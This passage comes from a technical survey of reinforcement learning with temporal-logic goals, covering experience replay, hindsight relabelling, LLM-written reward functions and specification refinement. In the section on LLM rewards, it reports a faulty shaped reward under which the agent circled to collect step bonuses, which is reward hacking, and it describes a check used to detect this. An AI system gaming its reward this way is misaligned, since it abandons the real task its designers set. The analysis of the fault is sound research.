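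Voloshin, Verma and Yue combine this kind of replay with acceptance discounting, and Shao and Kwiatkowska combine it with the variant whose discount can differ from one accepting visit to the next. Shao's thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, develops the second combination in a chapter on LTL, tests it on a probabilistic gate, a frozen lake and an office, and claims better sample efficiency than existing methods. The replay speeds up learning, but the proof of optimality relies on the reward.

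The gain is limited because an automaton with five states gives at most five updates per real step, and some may be useless. For the four-cell robot, for example, the only other automaton state is *trap*, from which nothing can be achieved. The replay also doesn't produce any environment transition that the learner hasn't seen, so it wouldn't have helped with the two levers.

### Choosing the goal afterwards

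*Hindsight experience replay* reuses failed runs. Suppose a car should park at A but ends up at B. The learner stores the run a second time as a successful attempt to reach B. A neural network that takes the goal as an input can learn from such runs how to reach places in general, and eventually A.

An ordinary automaton gives such a network little information, because a label like "parked" doesn't specify where the car has to be. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a temporal logic for finite runs in which the basic statements can be formulas about numbers, such as (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r². A general-purpose solver evaluates these formulas at each step, so nobody has to program the labels by hand. The goal is a product state in which the automaton is about to accept.

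Olivieri and colleagues combine both kinds of replay. For an automaton with |Q| states, each real run yields |Q| counterfactual copies, and relabelling the goals brings the number of artificial runs to 2|Q|. They tested the combination on a simulated car park and a robot arm, comparing it with each method alone and with no replay. They repeated each of the four parking experiments 20 times. Counterfactual copies helped most when the automaton was complicated, while hindsight relabelling helped most when the goal was hard to find. On the hardest parking task, only the combination produced a successful policy.

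They don't prove that the replay keeps the same policies optimal, and it may not when the environment involves chance. Counterfactual replay tries every automaton state regardless of what happened, but hindsight replay sets the goal after the outcome is known, so every relabelled run is a success. Suppose action B reaches the goal half the time and otherwise fails. Action A leads to a corridor with probability 0.6, and from there a right turn always reaches the goal, but the learner takes that turn only 5% of the time while exploring. A is the better choice because, followed by the right turn, it reaches the goal with probability 0.6, compared with 0.5 for B.

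After 100 tries of B, the learner has 50 successes and 50 failures, plus 50 relabelled successes, so B's success rate in the data is 100/150, or 0.67. After 100 tries of A, 60 runs have reached the corridor and only three have reached the goal. The relabelled copies add three successes, so A's rate is 63/103, or 0.61, and the learner wrongly prefers B. This error can't occur in an environment without chance.

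*DeepLTL* instead aims to avoid retraining, by learning a policy that can carry out formulas it has never seen. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, count it among the methods that solve complex LTL tasks without further training. Its acceptance-based discount is faithful for suitable settings, but this applies only to the policy that maximises the reward for a given formula. Whether the network comes close to that policy on a new formula has to be tested experimentally.

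### Rewards written by a language model

Other methods drop the guarantee. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions in Python for small grid tasks, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. In the refined version, the model revised its code up to three times. Before each revision, an agent trained on the current reward for 500 episodes, and the model received the results and warnings about likely faults. Full training took 3,000 episodes. The table gives average success rates over ten runs, in percent, for five of the nine grid tasks.

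| Task | No added reward | Model's first attempt | After refinement | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The gains on the first two tasks are large. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did better with no help at all.

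One of the faulty rewards had almost the same flaw as the bicycle reward. It gave 0.02 for every step forward in DoorKey-8×8, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. These experiments used γ = 0.99, so the discounted sum of the step rewards can be as much as 2, which is more than a final reward of 1.

Wang and colleagues look for this fault by checking whether the shaped reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%. The check works only because they measure success separately from the reward, and it also gives false positives. In a small test with three runs per setting, switching the check off raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

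It's also unclear how much the feedback itself contributed. When the model received only the numerical results, with no description of common faults, success on KeyCorridor fell to 11.5%. When it received a general list of common faults but no specific warnings, success was 70.7%. A further comparison, across three language models and two tasks, gave the same general advice for first attempts and refinements. None of the six differences between first attempts and refinements was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the model in advance what tends to go wrong.

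Wang and colleagues say their rewards are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. They don't test this, but an engineer could restore that guarantee by asking the language model for Φ instead of the reward and having fixed code compute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A poor Φ could then slow the learner down, but it couldn't make circling optimal.

### Changing the specification instead

Ambadkar and colleagues leave the reward method alone and edit the specification. Their program, AutoSpec, handles tasks made up of "reach this region while staying in that one", which it arranges as a graph with one such task on each edge. When the learned policy for an edge succeeds with a probability below some threshold, AutoSpec samples runs and tries four repairs in order:

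1. It shrinks the target to the part that runs have reached, and removes from the safe region the places where runs went wrong.
2. It adds a waypoint.
3. It removes starting points from which the policy failed.
4. It looks for another route through the graph.

In one example with nine rooms, the region for an intermediate stop included a trap from which the robot could never recover. The original specification allowed the robot to stop in the trap, and the refined one excluded the trap from the region.

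Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. A policy is therefore at least as likely to satisfy the original specification as the refined one.

But a reward derived from the refined specification is at best faithful to that specification. Suppose the original target consists of two rooms, and the robot can reach the near one with probability 0.8 and the far one with probability 0.95. If early runs reach only the near room, the first repair removes the far room from the target. A reward perfectly faithful to the refined specification then leads the learner to a policy that succeeds with probability 0.8, because the better policy of going to the far room receives no reward.

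This doesn't matter to an engineer who needs a success probability of at least 0.8 but not the maximum. She does have to set the threshold carefully, because AutoSpec applies it to each edge separately. If a task has five edges in a row and each succeeds independently with probability 0.9, the whole task succeeds with probability of about 0.59.
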